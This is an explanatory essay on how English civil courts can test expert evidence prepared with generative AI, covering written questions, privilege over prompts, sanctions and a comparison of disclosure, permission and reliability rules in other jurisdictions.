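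Long lists of questions to experts tend to backfire. In *Mustard v Flowers* (2019), described in *A Matter of Clarification*, the defendant's medical experts asked the court for directions about the claimant's questions, complaining that these felt like cross-examination. The court called the number of questions "unprecedented". A few precise questions can achieve far more. Kinsey (2021), in *Civil Procedure Rules*, recalls a bus passenger whose injury claim lost all prospects of success after the defendant put questions to his medical expert.

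If an expert has hidden AI use, the clue may appear months later, after the 28-day limit has passed, and the hospital would then need permission to ask written questions. These questions matter most in lower-value cases. On the fast track, which generally handles claims worth up to £25,000, experts do not attend the hearing unless the interests of justice require it, so they may never be questioned in person.

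### The experts' meeting

Under rule 35.12, the court can direct the two sides' experts to discuss the case and then write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, with reasons. Under PD 35, lawyers may not attend the discussion unless the court orders otherwise or everyone, including the experts, agrees.

The hospital's expert is also an orthopaedic surgeon, well placed to notice an opinion that its author cannot explain. He can compare the AI chronology with his own reading of the records, and the two experts can look together at any entry it missed. But nobody may refer to the content of the experts' discussion at trial unless the parties agree. Without that agreement, if the claimant's expert admits to him that Copilot wrote her paragraph on causation, the hospital's barrister cannot quote the admission. The hospital's expert should therefore ask her to record the point in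 the joint statement, which the judge will read. She does not need the claimant's permission to sign it, but if she has significantly changed her opinion, she must add a note explaining why.

Agreement between experts is less reassuring if both used AI. Two surgeons who put the same question to the same chatbot may agree because they read the same answer, and the judge would treat their opinions as independent. Each expert needs to know how the other reached their opinion before relying on the agreement.

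### Whether the other side can see the prompts

An expert's prompts can show whether she asked a neutral question or requested a particular answer. In the Texas explosion case, American lawyers questioned 3M's expert under oath before trial and then obtained his prompts. English civil procedure does not routinely allow experts to be questioned this way, so the hospital would usually have to ask the court for an order.

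Privilege is the main obstacle to testing AI-assisted evidence. The Expert Witness Institute explains that litigation privilege generally protects communications between solicitors and the experts they instruct. In *Jackson v Marley Davenport* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a party who serves an expert's final report does not have to hand over earlier drafts.

Under rule 35.10, the instructions that an expert's report must summarise are not privileged. But under rule 35.10(4) the court cannot order disclosure of a specific document containing them, or allow the other side to question the expert about them in court, unless it has reasonable grounds to think the expert has stated them inaccurately or incompletely.

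This exception fits a solicitor's use of AI better than an expert's. If a solicitor sent the surgeon a draft report written by AI and she did not mention it, her account of her instructions would be incomplete and the court could order the claimant to produce the draft. The surgeon's own prompts are not instructions in the ordinary sense, because she wrote them and sent them to a machine. Rule 35.10(4) therefore does not remove any privilege they have, and its limit on questioning does not protect her from questions about them in court.

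The New Law Journal (2024) describes a case involving an aide-memoire connected to an expert. The court could not tell whether the document formed part of the expert's instructions, so it had no power under rule 35.10 to order disclosure. But the rule did not prevent cross-examination about communications that went beyond the factual basis of the opinion. Privilege might have prevented it, but did not on the facts. The other side could similarly be unable to see an expert's AI prompts but free to cross-examine the expert about them.

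The hospital could also rely on rule 31.14, which lets a party apply to inspect a document mentioned in an expert's report. If the surgeon declares that she has kept her prompts, they may therefore be easier to obtain. Under rule 35.9, the court can also order a party to write down information that the other side cannot reasonably get. That would suit AI use well, because the claimant could explain what the surgeon asked and what the tool produced without handing over hundreds of pages of chat.

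The choice of tool may matter too, since privilege depends on confidentiality. The law firm CMS quotes a 2026 decision in which an immigration tribunal commented that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain and waives privilege. This overstates what the technology does, because documents uploaded to a chatbot do not normally appear on the internet. It is also doubtful that an expert can waive a privilege that belongs to the client. American judges have not settled the matter either. *Prompting privilege?*, by Bourton, Whittaker and Kolodziej, compares two recent American decisions that reached contrasting results on documents made with public AI tools.

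### The Connecticut order of 2026

The clearest order to produce an expert's prompts comes from a federal court in Connecticut, where the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven. The foundation's expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, and her research assistant used GPT-4o to pick out potentially relevant documents from those the defendants had produced. She disclosed the AI use in her report, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026), and Shell then sought the prompts.

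In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Thomas Farrish, ordered the foundation to produce the prompts. He reasoned that an expert's method is open to pre-trial disclosure and that the way Oreskes narrowed down the documents was part of her method. The foundation relied on an agreement between the parties that protected experts' notes, drafts and communications, but he found that it did not clearly cover prompts. The foundation also said it had nothing more to produce. Farrish thought Shell had good reason to doubt this, because the research assistant had referred to prompts in his sworn statement.

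Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November and gave the foundation until 18 December to comply. He added that Oreskes's team had used the prompts to decide which documents she would read, so the prompts were part of "the basis" for her opinions. American federal rules require an expert's report to contain that basis. Nobody kept a complete record of the prompts, so Shell may get less from the order than it hopes.

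The decision does not bind English judges, and American parties generally have to disclose more before trial. But Oliver's point about document selection would also apply to the surgeon's 3,000 pages if her prompts determined which of them she read. An English judge who accepted this reasoning might still prefer a written explanation to the full prompts. Charlotin, who keeps a database of rulings on access to AI records, had found only nine up to and including the May order, so judges everywhere have few earlier rulings to consult.

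English courts can be more intrusive when they suspect something improper. Reed Smith describes *R v FGD* (2026), a criminal case in which a complainant produced screenshots during cross-examination. The judge ordered that the complainant's phone be examined, which revealed AI-written practice questions for cross-examination, with suggested answers. The Court of Appeal held that this was coaching, which is forbidden. It warned all witnesses against using AI to prepare for giving evidence, so an expert should not rehearse cross-examination with a chatbot.

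### Why the challenge must be put to the expert

If the hospital's barrister told the judge in closing that the surgeon's report reads like the work of a chatbot, without first giving her a chance to explain herself, the argument would probably fail under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023).

Peter Griffiths fell seriously ill on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey and sued the tour operator, TUI. His expert, Professor Hugh Pennington, concluded that contaminated food or drink at the hotel was the probable cause. TUI put written questions to him but called no expert of its own and did not ask to cross-examine him. On the afternoon before the trial, TUI's barrister served a document criticising gaps in his reasoning, such as his failure to rule out a meal in the local town as the cause. The trial judge accepted the criticisms and dismissed the claim.

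The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the result. A party who wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on a material point must normally challenge it in cross-examination. The rule covers experts as well as witnesses of fact. It makes the trial fair to the party who called the witness and lets the judge hear the witness's answer before deciding. It also protects the expert's reputation. TUI had not warned Pennington in its written questions of the criticisms it later made.

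Two of the rule's exceptions could matter for AI. Focused written questions can replace cross-examination if they give the expert a fair chance to answer the criticism. If the hospital asked the surgeon exactly how she used AI and she answered evasively, it might be able to rely on her evasion without cross-examining her. A serious breach of PD 35 may also be an exception, although Lord Hodge advised any party who wants to use it to ask the trial judge for directions first. If the Rule Committee adds the AI declaration to PD 35, omitting the declaration would become such a breach.

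### Questions an advocate might ask

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith warned experts to expect searching questions, though nobody has published a standard set. These would suit the surgeon:

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of your report did AI write or change? | "It edited my dictation into paragraphs 31 to 34. I have the recording." | "It only helped with presentation." |
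| What did you ask it? | "For studies on both sides of the question. I kept the prompts." | "I don't remember." |
| Which records did you not read yourself? | "The older ones my word search didn't find." | "I reviewed everything." |
| What did it get wrong? | "It missed an X-ray from 2019." | "Nothing that I noticed." |
| Would your opinion change if the hospital had found the fracture after one month? | She applies her reasoning to the new facts. | She repeats the paragraph in her report. |
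| Why did your report not mention this? | "It corrected my spelling and nothing else." | "Nobody asked me." |

Vague answers leave the judge unable to tell what the expert did. In *Matter of Weber*, the expert could not recall his prompts, and the National Law Review says his credibility "fell apart". An expert who says the tool made no mistakes may not have checked for them.

The question about an earlier diagnosis is the hardest to answer without understanding the opinion, and it is useful even if no prompts survive. A surgeon who worked out why a three-month delay caused arthritis can explain what a one-month delay would have done, whereas one who took the paragraph from AI knows only its conclusion. But the question tests what she understands at trial. A competent surgeon with several months to study an AI-written opinion could learn to defend it well, and cross-examination would not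 reveal where it came from.

Admitting AI use in court may not be enough either. According to Irish Legal News' *US*, 3M's expert admitted in court that ChatGPT had created most of his report but still defended his credentials. Large parts of the report were identical to ChatGPT's output, so his qualifications were no longer the main issue.

### Less weight, or no evidence at all

In practice, English judges have responded to AI use by giving the evidence less weight. This happened to the social worker's evidence in *Cornwall Council v M*, and Judge Klein took a similar approach to witnesses of fact in *Godwin v Godwin* (2026).

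Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements* describes a dispute between two brothers over how to lay their father's body to rest, in which neither side had a lawyer. The defendant and his former wife referred to ChatGPT in their statements as a "digital assistant". They said it had not added, removed or rearranged any words, but their first drafts were missing.

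CMS reports that Klein saw no good reason for two sophisticated people to use ChatGPT when Word could check their spelling. They also did not satisfactorily explain why they had called ChatGPT a digital assistant, and he could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied that phrase too. He approached their evidence cautiously because he could not be sure that the words were theirs, but he did not find that they had lied.

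The rule about using the witness's own words does not apply to expert reports, so the decision does not directly govern them. But the witnesses' vague disclosure made the judge more suspicious, and an expert who writes "digital tools assisted with presentation" when a chatbot reorganised the argument can expect the same reaction.

A civil court can take the more severe step of excluding the evidence. Rule 32.1 lets it exclude evidence that would otherwise be admissible, and an expert needs the court's permission to give evidence at all. A federal judge in Minnesota excluded Jeff Hancock's statement in *Kohls v Ellison*, but no English civil court appears to have excluded an expert's report because of AI. In *R v FGD*, the Court of Appeal accepted that exclusion might be necessary in an extreme case of AI being used to prepare evidence.

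Dyer and colleagues report that the consequences of unchecked AI use in American cases range from a mild reprimand to complete exclusion of the evidence, and warn that exclusion can end a patent claim. It would probably end the wrist claim too, since the claimant could not prove causation without a surgeon's evidence. He may not have known that the surgeon used AI, which gives a judge a good reason to reduce the weight of her evidence rather than exclude it, unless the problem makes it worthless.

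### Costs, criticism and referral

A party whose expert wastes the court's time can expect to pay costs, and the expert may have to pay as well. The High Court held in *Phillips v Symes* (2004) that it can order an expert to pay costs caused by a flagrant, reckless disregard of the expert's duty to the court. In *Thimmaya v Lancashire NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), a county court ordered a spinal surgeon to pay about £89,000 after he could not state the test for negligence when cross-examined. Neither case involved AI, but if an expert hid that AI wrote their opinion and the claim collapsed at trial, the opposing party could seek a similar order, though it would have to prove much more than carelessness.

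Judges have already criticised experts publicly over AI. They need no special power to do so, because they give reasons for rejecting evidence and usually publish them with the expert's name. For an expert who depends on solicitors for work, one critical paragraph may do more harm than a fine. Opposing barristers can find it years later and ask the expert about it in another case.

A judge can also refer an expert to a professional regulator. In *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006), the Court of Appeal confirmed that giving evidence in court does not protect a doctor from disciplinary proceedings about that evidence. The regulator could restrict a doctor's practice or remove her from the register. There is no known English case of a judge referring an expert for using AI. However, an expert who uploaded a patient's records to a public chatbot could face a complaint even if her opinion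 was sound.

### Negligence and contempt

Until 2011 a client could not sue their own expert for negligence over evidence prepared for court. The Supreme Court ended that immunity in *Jones v Kaney*. Dr Kaney, a psychologist, had assessed Mr Jones for his injury claim after a drunk driver hit him on his motorcycle. She signed a joint statement agreeing that he did not have post-traumatic stress disorder. According to Mr Jones, she later said that the statement did not reflect her discussion with the other expert and that she had felt pressured to agree. He settled his claim for much less than he had hoped and sued her.

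The wrist patient could bring a similar claim if the surgeon carelessly relied on AI and he lost his case as a result. He would have to prove that a competent surgeon would not have used AI that way and that he would otherwise have had a real chance of a better result. Proof that she hid her use of AI would not be enough by itself, because a correct opinion would have caused him no loss. The hospital could not sue her under *Jones*, which concerned only an expert's liability to their own client. Negligence claims over experts' use of AI are possible but not yet established.

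Contempt of court can lead to up to two years in prison. In *Liverpool Victoria v Zafar* (2019), a GP wrote that a man hurt in a car accident had recovered within about a week. At a solicitor's request, he changed the report to describe symptoms lasting several months, without examining the man again. The High Court gave him a suspended sentence of six months, which the Court of Appeal thought too lenient but did not increase. The Court of Appeal held that an expert who signs a false statement without caring whether it is true commits a serious contempt and should usually expect to go to prison.

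Under the present rules, an expert who doesn't mention using AI is not in contempt if she honestly holds the opinion she gives. She runs a much greater risk of contempt if she signs an AI draft without reading it. If the draft includes "I found reduced grip strength on examination" and a surgeon signs it without having tested the patient's grip, she has verified a false statement without caring whether it was true. If experts had to sign a declaration about their AI use, an expert who knowingly gave a false account in it could also be in contempt. No English court appears to have punished an expert for contempt over AI.

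### How far *Ayinde* applies to experts

In *Ayinde*, the High Court dealt with two cases. A barrister in one cited authorities that did not exist, and a solicitor in the other relied on false citations from his client, who had used AI. Dame Victoria Sharp held that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI research against reliable sources before using it. Bond Solon lists the sanctions she described: a reprimand, costs orders, regulatory investigation, contempt proceedings and referral to the police for perverting the course of justice. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It considered that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them.

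Bond Solon argues that the principles are relevant to experts. The duty to check certainly is, since experts' duties already require it. The procedure does not apply in the same way, because the court was using its power to supervise the lawyers who appear before it, and that power does not extend to experts. A judge who wanted to act against an expert would have to rely on the powers that already apply to experts.

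*Ayinde* may affect the instructing solicitor more directly. In that case, a solicitor who relied on his client's research could not excuse the false citations because someone else had found them. A court might be equally unsympathetic to a solicitor who serves an expert's report containing invented articles, particularly if a two-minute search would have exposed them. A solicitor can easily check that an article exists, but usually needs another surgeon to judge whether the surgeon has understood it correctly.

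## Whether disclosure works better than a ban, prior permission or no rule

Every way of testing AI-assisted evidence works better when the other side knows that the expert used AI. A declaration tells them, but other jurisdictions have taken different approaches. New South Wales makes experts ask for permission before using AI, Singapore requires no statement unless the court asks for one, and American rule-makers have spent three years considering a test of whether AI output is reliable. The Civil Justice Council looked briefly at foreign practice in February 2026 and found no clear international consensus. Disclosure looks better than the alternatives for expert reports, but experiments suggest that it will put honest experts at a disadvantage.

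### Permission first in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales issued the first version of its practice note SC Gen 23, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, in 2024. The court revised the note in January 2025, and the revised version took effect on 3 February.

Under the note, nobody may use generative AI to "draft or prepare the content" of all or part of an expert report without the court's prior permission. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales used the same words in its version for planning and environmental disputes, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*. An expert who obtains permission must say in the report which parts relied on AI, name the program and version, and attach a record of how they used it, such as the prompts. New South Wales therefore requires both permission and disclosure, and the disclosure is more detailed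 than anyone has proposed for England.

Alvarez & Marsal's *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports*, a consultancy's guide, calls these requirements some of the most cautious in the world. But the note does not cover software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or formats text, or search engines that list websites. The surgeon in the wrist case could use software to transcribe her dictated report and translate the claimant's Polish records without permission, but she would need permission before using AI to draft her paragraph on causation.

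She would also have to take care with the records themselves. The NSW Government Gazette's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a general prohibition on putting certain material into an AI system unless it stays confidential there. The prohibition covers documents produced on subpoena and information that a party may use only for the case.

The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted SC Gen 23 from the day it took effect, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* adopted it from January 2026. Other judges in the state evidently find the approach workable, but its adoption does not show that it has made reports more reliable.

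Prior permission has some advantages. An expert knows before starting whether the court accepts the planned use, and the other side can object before anyone has paid for the work. English courts could add this requirement easily in some cases, because a party already needs permission to rely on an expert and could describe the planned use of AI in the same application. The Civil Justice Council asked in February whether the rules should let a party apply for permission to use AI for a specific purpose.

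The main difficulty with requiring prior permission is timing. The wrist patient needs a surgeon's opinion before he can decide whether to sue, and at that stage there is no judge to ask. New South Wales allows for this in professional negligence claims. Practice Source's *NSW Supreme Court Practice Note on AI & Litigation* explains that the parties to these claims must sort out any use of generative AI at the first directions hearing. By then the surgeon has written her report, so the judge is in effect deciding whether to accept it. Even when an expert can ask in time, the judge has to decide whether AI suits a task before seeing the results. Under a disclosure rule, the judge can decide after reading the report and hearing what the opposing expert thinks of it.

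A complete ban would spare judges that decision, but it would rule out good uses of AI along with bad ones. It would also give experts a strong reason not to disclose even a harmless use, because their evidence would be excluded if they did. New South Wales comes close to a ban only for witnesses of fact, whose statements must include a declaration that AI did not generate their content.

### No statement in Singapore, and notices in America

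Singapore's guide for court users does not prohibit AI in court documents, and lawyers need not say upfront that they used it. According to the Civil Justice Council, the court may ask a user to declare that they complied with the guide. The guide emphasises accuracy and tells users not to generate evidence with AI. It is aimed at lawyers and people who represent themselves, so it applies to an expert's report mainly through the party who files it.

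Singapore's approach saves judges from reading declarations that make no difference to the case. The council takes a similar approach with lawyers in England. Legal Futures quotes its final report as saying that regulation should start with "legal representatives and their professional regulators". But Singapore's approach depends on the court knowing when to ask, and an opinion that a surgeon has taken from AI may not look suspicious.

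Some American judges require people to disclose AI use when they file a document. In the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania went further in an order issued in May 2025. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document filed in one of his cases must identify the AI-generated portions, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record.

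These rules address false citations by lawyers and fit experts poorly. The Texas rule does not cover an expert's report, because a report is not a brief. Arteaga's order extends to any "other paper" filed with the court, which could include a report attached to a motion, but the duty falls on the lawyer or unrepresented party who files it. The certificate would not have helped in *Kohls v Ellison*, because it covers citations to law and the record, and the invented sources Jeff Hancock cited were academic articles. The ruling in *Matter of Weber* that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it is closer to what the council has recommended.

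### A reliability test that has stalled

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires the party calling an expert to show that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that this test applies when an expert relies on AI. The committee, which Furman chairs, was worried that a party could offer AI output without calling an expert at all, for example by having a technician type in a question and print the answer without knowing whether the system works.

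Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that output. Under the latest draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The rule would not apply to the wrist surgeon, who gives evidence in person, but the note accompanying the draft suggests good questions for her. Did the system's training data represent people like the claimant? Has anyone tested it on similar problems, and has anyone independent of its developer evaluated it? Can anyone reproduce or audit the output? If she had asked a general chatbot for the claimant's chance of developing arthritis, she would struggle to answer most of these. The draft does not require an explanation of how the system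 reached its answer, provided that validation studies show a low error rate.

The rule is a long way from taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that it was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Civil liberties lawyers said that courts needed the rule now, especially in criminal cases. A few commentators saw no problem yet, and most thought that the original phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but decided not to seek another round of public comment, and in June the body above it sent the proposal back for further study.

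Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version of the rule is more than three years away at the earliest, which means 2029 or later. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the advocacy group LCJ, says the committee scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

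A court can learn from a declaration that an expert used AI, then apply a reliability test to decide what to do with the output. English civil judges could use the American committee's questions when deciding how much weight to give a report, without adopting its rule. The American experience also suggests that rules on AI are hard to draft. The committee spent years on a narrow rule and still has to settle how to define AI, a problem that the Civil Justice Council also raised with its consultees.

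### Ontario and arbitration leave more to the decision-maker

*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules that give judges control over such evidence. If a party acknowledges that AI produced all or part of a piece of evidence, the judge may require the system's name, training data, inputs and prompts, and proof that it is valid and reliable. If the party does not acknowledge this and the court finds out, the court will presume the evidence inadmissible. Ontario's Attorney General has the draft, and the committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised wording in November.

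Lauwers gives the example of asking AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, and then to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. The two prompts would produce materially different results, so the court has good reason to see them. But prompts may also reveal a party's strategy and may be privileged. Under the draft, a party may refuse to hand them over but risks losing the evidence. This would suit England well because it is unclear there whether the other side can insist on seeing an expert's prompts. The surgeon could keep her prompts private and accept that the judge may rely on her less.

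The presumption against concealed AI evidence is harder to recommend for expert reports. It is aimed mainly at fabricated video and audio, where the whole item is either genuine or not. An expert report may contain one undeclared AI-generated paragraph in forty pages of sound work, and excluding the whole report would usually go too far.

In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private tribunal and largely choose their own procedure. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) encourages them to settle the use of AI early, and includes a model agreement and model orders. The tribunal may require disclosure where AI could affect the evidence or the outcome. The guideline has no force unless the parties or the tribunal adopt it, so it is less useful as a model for courts, where one side often refuses to agree. But an English judge could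 similarly address experts' use of AI early, at the first case management hearing, which usually takes place before the parties have exchanged all their reports.

### What disclosure offers that the alternatives do not

Disclosure lets the opposing expert look for what the AI may have missed, such as entries left out of the surgeon's chronology. With a prior-permission rule, he would learn only that a judge had approved the plan, and under Singapore's approach he might never learn that AI had made the chronology.

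Disclosure also puts opposing experts on more equal terms than a rule that only scrupulous experts follow. The council saw an "obvious potential" for undisclosed use to undermine the level playing field. An expert with a good AI tool can search far more literature in a day than one without, and may seem better informed. Disclosure does not give the other expert the same tool, but the judge learns why one report cites far more studies and can ask how many of them the expert read.

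Most importantly, a declaration tells the court whose opinion it has, which neither a reliability test nor a check of citations would do.

Opponents of a new rule reply that none of this matters if the expert has checked and signed the work. The signature makes the expert responsible, as it does when a junior colleague prepares a draft. This argument depends on how well the expert checked the work.

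### Whether professionals catch the errors

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

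*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, had been taught about the chatbot's weaknesses and were free to ignore its advice.

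Better AI may make people check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. This finding probably matters more now, because current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so an expert has fewer reasons to stay alert.

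These results carry over fairly well to the surgeon, who is also a professional reviewing a machine's suggestion in her own field. She may check more carefully than the participants did, because she has more time and expects cross-examination. But she also has 3,000 pages, much more material than the short cases the participants had. None of the studies tested an expert witness editing a report.

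These findings apply less directly to a judge. A judge sitting alone usually reads the expert's interpretation of the AI output rather than the output itself, and without medical training is unlikely to notice an error that radiologists miss. The opposing expert is best placed to find it, having both the training and a reason to look. This is a strong argument for telling the opposing expert what the AI did, rather than relying on the report author's assurance that they checked everything.

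Lauwers is also concerned that people who start with AI often cannot explain their answer minutes later. He cites a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and says he has seen the same problem in lawyers questioned from the bench. In that study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays. Of the 18 who used ChatGPT, 15 could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay soon afterwards, compared with two of the 18 who wrote unaided. The study's test was of quoting a sentence rather than explaining an argument, and an expert has months to prepare for trial. The result is still a reason for the surgeon to dictate her own opinion before she opens a chatbot.

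### Experts may lose trust by being honest

If judges think less of any expert who mentions AI, a disclosure rule will penalise the experts who obey it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments on the more general question of whether disclosing AI use reduces trust. In most of them, participants read about someone who had done a piece of work and rated how much they trusted that person. Some participants were told that the person had used AI.

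Disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust. Students trusted a professor about 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a company about 18% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer about 20% less. Trust fell with each wording the researchers tried, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The fall was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. Much of it seemed to arise because people regarded work done with AI as less legitimate.

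Another result in favour of disclosure is that people lost more trust in somebody whose AI use was revealed by a third party than in somebody who disclosed it. But suppose disclosure lowers trust in an expert by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 32 (the second figure is invented). An expert who cared only about trust would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was more than one in two. A rule therefore needs both a reasonable chance of discovery and a penalty beyond embarrassment.

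The experiments are an imperfect guide to how a judge sitting alone would react, and judges sit alone in nearly all English civil trials. The participants read a short description and gave a rating, whereas a judge hears the surgeon answer questions, compares her with another expert and has to publish reasons that an appeal court can examine. Her use of AI would be a poor reason by itself for discounting her evidence. If both experts have declared similar uses, a general dislike of AI doesn't give either side much advantage.

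However, legal training does not make judges immune to irrelevant information. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 American magistrate judges how much they would award a badly injured claimant. Some of the judges first had to rule on a hopeless application to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the judges who had not seen the application. Similarly, a judge who means to ignore an expert's harmless use of AI could still trust the report a little less.

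Mock jurors also respond to an AI system's findings. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In the version about a brain bleed, the radiologist always made the same mistake, but 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not involve AI, 73% when an AI system had detected the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too.

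The study concerned a defendant, not an expert witness, but it suggests a risk for the surgeon. If her records show that she overruled a chatbot, the hospital may present this as a mistake, though it could equally show independent judgment. A judge is better placed than a mock juror to ask how often the chatbot is right about wrists. The most useful test would be to give working judges the same expert report with and without an AI declaration, but no published experiment appears to have done this.

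Some loss of trust is also deserved, because a declaration exists partly so that a judge can rely less on an opinion that AI largely wrote. The loss is unfair only when the judge marks down a careful expert merely for mentioning AI. A detailed declaration helps the judge distinguish between these cases, although Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that good wording will not prevent the loss of trust entirely.

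### Experts may simply not declare

A disclosure rule relies on people to report their own use of AI. The Civil Justice Council acknowledged that, for litigants without lawyers, a requirement to make a declaration "might of course be ignored". An expert could ignore one too, and no software can reliably prove that AI wrote a passage, particularly one that a human has edited.

Known cases of undeclared AI use in expert reports may not show how common it is. The same problem arises with deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 American judges surveyed had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake. This could mean that deepfakes are rare in court, or that few people notice them.

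But the objection applies equally to the alternatives. An expert who would conceal AI use despite a disclosure rule would also use it without the permission New South Wales requires, or in breach of a ban. Disclosure is easier for an honest expert to comply with than either, so fewer people would have a reason to cheat. At present, an expert who says nothing about AI use may only have misread an unclear rule. If experts had to sign a declaration, anyone who concealed AI use by signing a false one would be lying to the court.

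English judges could handle suspected concealment of AI use much as the American committee's draft rule on deepfakes handles alleged fabrication. Under that rule, a party who alleges fabrication must first produce enough evidence to support the allegation. If it does, the other side must prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. A smooth style would not be enough to start an inquiry into an expert's report, but an invented article or a chatbot's stray comment would be. The expert would then have to produce drafts and prompts to show whose work the report was. This would protect experts from baseless accusations and give them a good reason to keep records.

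### Declarations may turn into boilerplate

AI is now part of word processors, search engines and medical records systems. If every expert has to mention using it, every report may end with the same paragraph, and judges will stop reading that paragraph. Expert reports already contain a similar statement, in which experts confirm that they understand their duty to the court. Good and bad reports both include it, so judges learn very little from it about a report's quality.

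Experts would be unsure what counts as influence, and cautious ones would declare everything, which would make this worse. The council accepted a version of this objection as it applies to lawyers.

The best answer is to ask for facts that differ from case to case, like those in the surgeon's longer declaration. She could ask a chatbot to write them, but she would have to defend them in the witness box. Leaving out the use of AI for spelling and transcription also keeps the declaration short enough to be worth reading.

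The council also worried that naming an AI tool might seem to shift responsibility from the person to the tool. An expert's declaration could have that effect if the expert wrote "The software omitted the entry" instead of "I relied on the software and did not read the page", which makes clear that the decision was the expert's.

A disclosure rule will need revision as habits change. Nobody expects experts to disclose that they used a calculator, and courts may one day see no need to disclose an AI literature search either, but they will probably always want to know if an expert relied on software to answer the question in the instructions.

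### Judges need not disclose their own use

The council's working group left judges' use of AI out of its inquiry. The judiciary's own guidance, updated in October 2025, allows judges to use AI for some tasks, such as summarising documents, and makes them personally responsible for what they produce. It does not generally require them to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. A judge could therefore use an AI summary of the surgeon's report without disclosing it, yet criticise her for not disclosing an AI summary of the records.

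Some judges disclose anyway. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax case that he decided on the papers, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall said that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents but not for legal research, and that the decision was entirely his own. The council wants experts to give a similar account of which tasks they gave to AI and which they kept.

Other systems restrict the decision-maker more. Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales issued guidelines under which judges should not use generative AI to assess evidence or formulate their reasons. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about their own use of AI, and tells them not to hand over their decisions to it.

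The usual defence of the English position is that judges and experts have different roles. The parties need to know where an expert's evidence came from in order to test it, whereas a judge gives reasons for a decision, and a party who thinks they are wrong can appeal. Nobody cross-examines a judge, and courts have never asked judges to say which parts of a file they read closely or what help a judicial assistant gave them.

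That answers most of the objection, but an appeal exposes bad reasoning much better than it exposes a missing fact. If an AI summary left out the surgeon's best point and the judge never read the original, the judgment might look sound, just as an expert's opinion can when it rests on an incomplete chronology. That is a good argument for asking judges to say when they relied on AI to read the evidence, as McNall did. It gives experts no reason to withhold the same information, because the parties need to test expert evidence however the judge works.
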